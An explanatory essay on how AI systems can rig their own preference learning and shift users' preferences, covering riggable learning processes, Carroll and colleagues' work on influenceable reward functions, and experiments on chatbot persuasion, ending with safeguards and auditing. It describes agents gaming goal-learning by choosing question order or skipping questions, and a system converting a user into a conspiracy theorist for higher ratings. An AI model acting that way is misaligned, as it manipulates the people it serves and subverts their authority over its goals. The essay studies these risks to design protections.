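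The theorem linking the two properties says that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, provided the set of possible environments is rich enough. The counterpart has the same expected goal after every history, so the agent behaves in the same way. For the child who finds all four combinations equally likely, the counterpart has these goals:

| Mother's answer, father's answer | Goal |
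|---|---|
| banker, banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| doctor, doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| one of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to give either answer, and the average of the two matching goals is still "banker". But some of these goals count success in the other career as a loss, which nobody intended. The theorem doesn't make the chess player's swap any less of a problem, because the behaviour is the same under both processes, and a process equivalent to an uninfluenceable one may still learn the wrong goal.

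Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent asked neither and took the money while its goal was still undecided. Its expected reward was 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the mother's answer. When all four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It scored 2.45 by the mother's answer, compared with 5.0 for the other agent.

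A flat-hunting assistant could face the same incentive. Suppose it scores a point if it secures whichever flat its questionnaire ranks first. It can always get A, but B and C each go to another tenant 80% of the time. With the answer probabilities in the pooled record, asking about A and B and then about B and C puts A first 45% of the time. The assistant succeeds 56% of the time with this order, compared with 27% and 26% with the other two orders. It would learn to use the order that favours A, even though nobody gave it a preference for A.

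Counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent must pursue whatever goal somebody writes in an envelope in the next hour. It can then choose its own goal by writing the message itself. But if it must pursue the goal that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing the message doesn't change its goal. The simulated agent that followed the mother's hypothetical answer used this method.

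This protects the person from the system but not from the designer, who could instruct the system to satisfy either the calm choices or the hurried choices recorded last month. Both instructions are uninfluenceable, because nothing the system does now can change those choices. But the calm choices lead to C and the hurried ones to B, and none of the theorems gives a reason to prefer either instruction.

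### People whose preferences the AI can change

An AI system cannot change a person's past choices, but it may be able to change their future preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study such systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each action can change both the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function for judging what the AI does. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have.

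In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob would rate this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them has a net gain by the third step, so it will convert him if its horizon is three steps or more.

The paper proves a more general result for an AI that can permanently change a person's reward function. If the average reward available after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that maximises these running ratings will make the change if its horizon is long enough. Short horizons aren't safe either, because clickbait yields reward immediately and does its damage later.

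Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | the person's as it would have developed without the AI | gives up on helping the person improve on that development |
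| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, with any influence on their preferences forbidden | may leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, looking one step ahead | still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | that of one reward function the designer considers correct | somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | that of every self the person could become | may permit only inaction |

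The initial-reward objective can still give an AI a reason to change the person, even though it ignores later preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he wants to stop. Because the AI can't alter what his original ambition was, an uninfluenceable learning process could have that ambition as its target and still lead to this result.

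The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every possible self would find it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. The cautious relations had the same weakness, since they left conflicting flats unranked.

These difficulties arise even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows all of Bob's reward functions and how each action would change them. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, the AI might be helping someone through a course of therapy that they dislike at first and later value. Because the mathematics is the same in both stories, the designer can't use it to decide which self to serve.

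### How far conversation moves stated preferences

Recent experiments show that even a short conversation with an AI model can shift what people say they value. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

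The conversations moved people towards personal values, such as achievement, and away from social ones. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. On average, all the groups slightly favoured social values at the start, but the three that talked to a model favoured personal values immediately afterwards. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, these three groups no longer differed significantly from the control group.

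This effect is modest and short-lived, but it may last long enough to influence a decision with lasting consequences, such as signing a lease. The groups that talked to a model also spent about four minutes longer on the task, so some of the effect may have come from extra thinking time. People's opinions of the models didn't predict how much their values shifted, which suggests that asking users whether they trust a system is a poor way to detect its influence.

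The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did shift them, for two weeks. Neutral chats had no such effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that argued for more defence spending, argued for less, or stayed neutral. The type of chatbot significantly affected people's preferences about defence spending but not about schools, crime prevention or the environment.

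Chatbots can also influence what people buy. In the experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers randomly marked one in five products as sponsored, so random choices would have been sponsored products about 20% of the time. When a chatbot promoted these products, more than half of participants chose one, even when they knew in advance that the chatbot would promote sponsored products.

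Repeated use may change which adviser people want. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and to say before and after whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Support from the AI shifted these preferences even when people hadn't chosen it.

A designer can also change people's answers without changing what those people are trying to achieve. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the scoring rules of a simple driving game and then asked them to compare pairs of routes. One group of 39 saw the points each route had collected, another group of 43 saw how far each route fell short of the best possible driving, and a control group of 42 saw neither figure. Both groups that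 saw a figure made choices significantly more in line with it than the control group did, although nobody had told them to use it.

Training people to compare routes in one of these ways also worked, with ten participants per group. When the researchers moved trained participants to a new game, those who learned to add up points kept doing so, but those who learned to compare routes with the best possible driving did not keep using that method, perhaps because it is more tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not in others.

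Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a way to improve AI training, because it makes people's answers easier for the learning algorithm to interpret. Reward functions learned from answers given with the figures on screen usually led to better driving. But the same participants could have given different answers about the same goal if they had seen a different screen.

These experiments measured values, policy preferences, purchases and judgements about routes. It might be even easier to influence how people resolve conflicts within their own preferences, since they already have reasons for each answer, but this is a guess.

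### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct protection against steering is to fix the whole procedure before the system meets the person, including the questions, their timing and the rules for interpreting answers. But this also prevents useful adjustments. *When and How to Ask* (2026) reports that no single way of asking worked well throughout a conversation, and that people did better with questions about general features early on and about specific items once their preferences were clearer. A fixed procedure is also harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants an unriggable one has to get a great deal right in advance.

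Asking about every pair equally often would expose cycles that a questionnaire might otherwise miss. For ten flats this takes 45 questions, compared with at most 25 if the questionnaire sorts the flats as it goes. That is reasonable for choosing a flat to rent, but too many for a minor choice such as a sandwich. For longer lists, checking a random sample of the skipped pairs takes fewer questions.

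Randomising the order of the questions takes that choice away from the system, so the assistant can no longer always secure A. If it picks one of the three orders for the flats at random, A ranks first 20% of the time, B 31% and C 49%. But one person in five with these preferences would still get the flat that usually loses to C, purely because of the random order.

Randomisation can also vary how the options appear. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, varied the order of the two options in each question and combined the answers. This works well against a habit of choosing whichever option comes first, but it can't remove every such bias. Rodemann and colleagues point out that problems such as a tendency to agree don't shrink as the amount of data grows.

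A system could also report where defensible repairs produce different rankings. For the flats, it might say that C comes first if calm and hurried choices count equally and B comes first if hurried choices count for more. This gives the person something concrete to think about. The latitude measure could limit such reports to differences that would leave the person worse off. Somebody still has to decide which repairs are defensible enough to include. Disclosure may also achieve little, given how many people bought promoted products after a warning. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which warnings failed to reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant.

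Returning the decision to the person respects their authority most directly, and seems right when the system has a lot of freedom and the decision matters. But it takes time, and people who settle their own conflicts often settle them differently a few weeks later. The system must also explain the conflict, and its explanation could influence the result. A fixed written summary might be safer than a chat, since people who talked to a model in the value experiment shifted more than those who only read.

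Banning all influence would be excessive, since good advice is supposed to change people's minds. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a standard for acceptable influence. It compares how people's views change after they discuss policy with an AI model to the changes seen in Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue with balanced information. The experiment covers six models and twelve topics, with conversations about travel as a control. The comparison is sensible for public policy, but no such poll exists for a choice between three flats. Using these polls as the standard is also a judgement about which influences are good.

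### Human advisers have latitude too

One could reply that human advisers have this freedom too. A letting agent decides which flat to show first, a doctor decides how to describe a risk, and a friend decides whether to bring up the commute. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. If we accept this freedom in human advisers, it would be odd to insist that a machine have none.

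The comparison with a letting agent is weaker at scale. The biases of a thousand agents partly cancel out, because one prefers quiet streets and another new kitchens, but a single AI system can push all its users the same way. Using several systems may not help. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models from three companies shifted people's values in very similar directions. Each model also gave different users very similar replies, although the users' messages varied much more.

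Speed matters because it lets a system search its options before asking anything. A letting agent has only a rough sense of what works on clients, but a system with a good model of the person could simulate every order of questions and pick the one most likely to produce its target answer. It could also refine its choice over millions of conversations. A bias too small for any one user to notice could then have a large total effect.

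An auditor can run a copy of the assistant on the same recorded answers, change the order of the questions, and see whether it recommends a different flat. This test would not work on a human letting agent, because the agent would remember the client.
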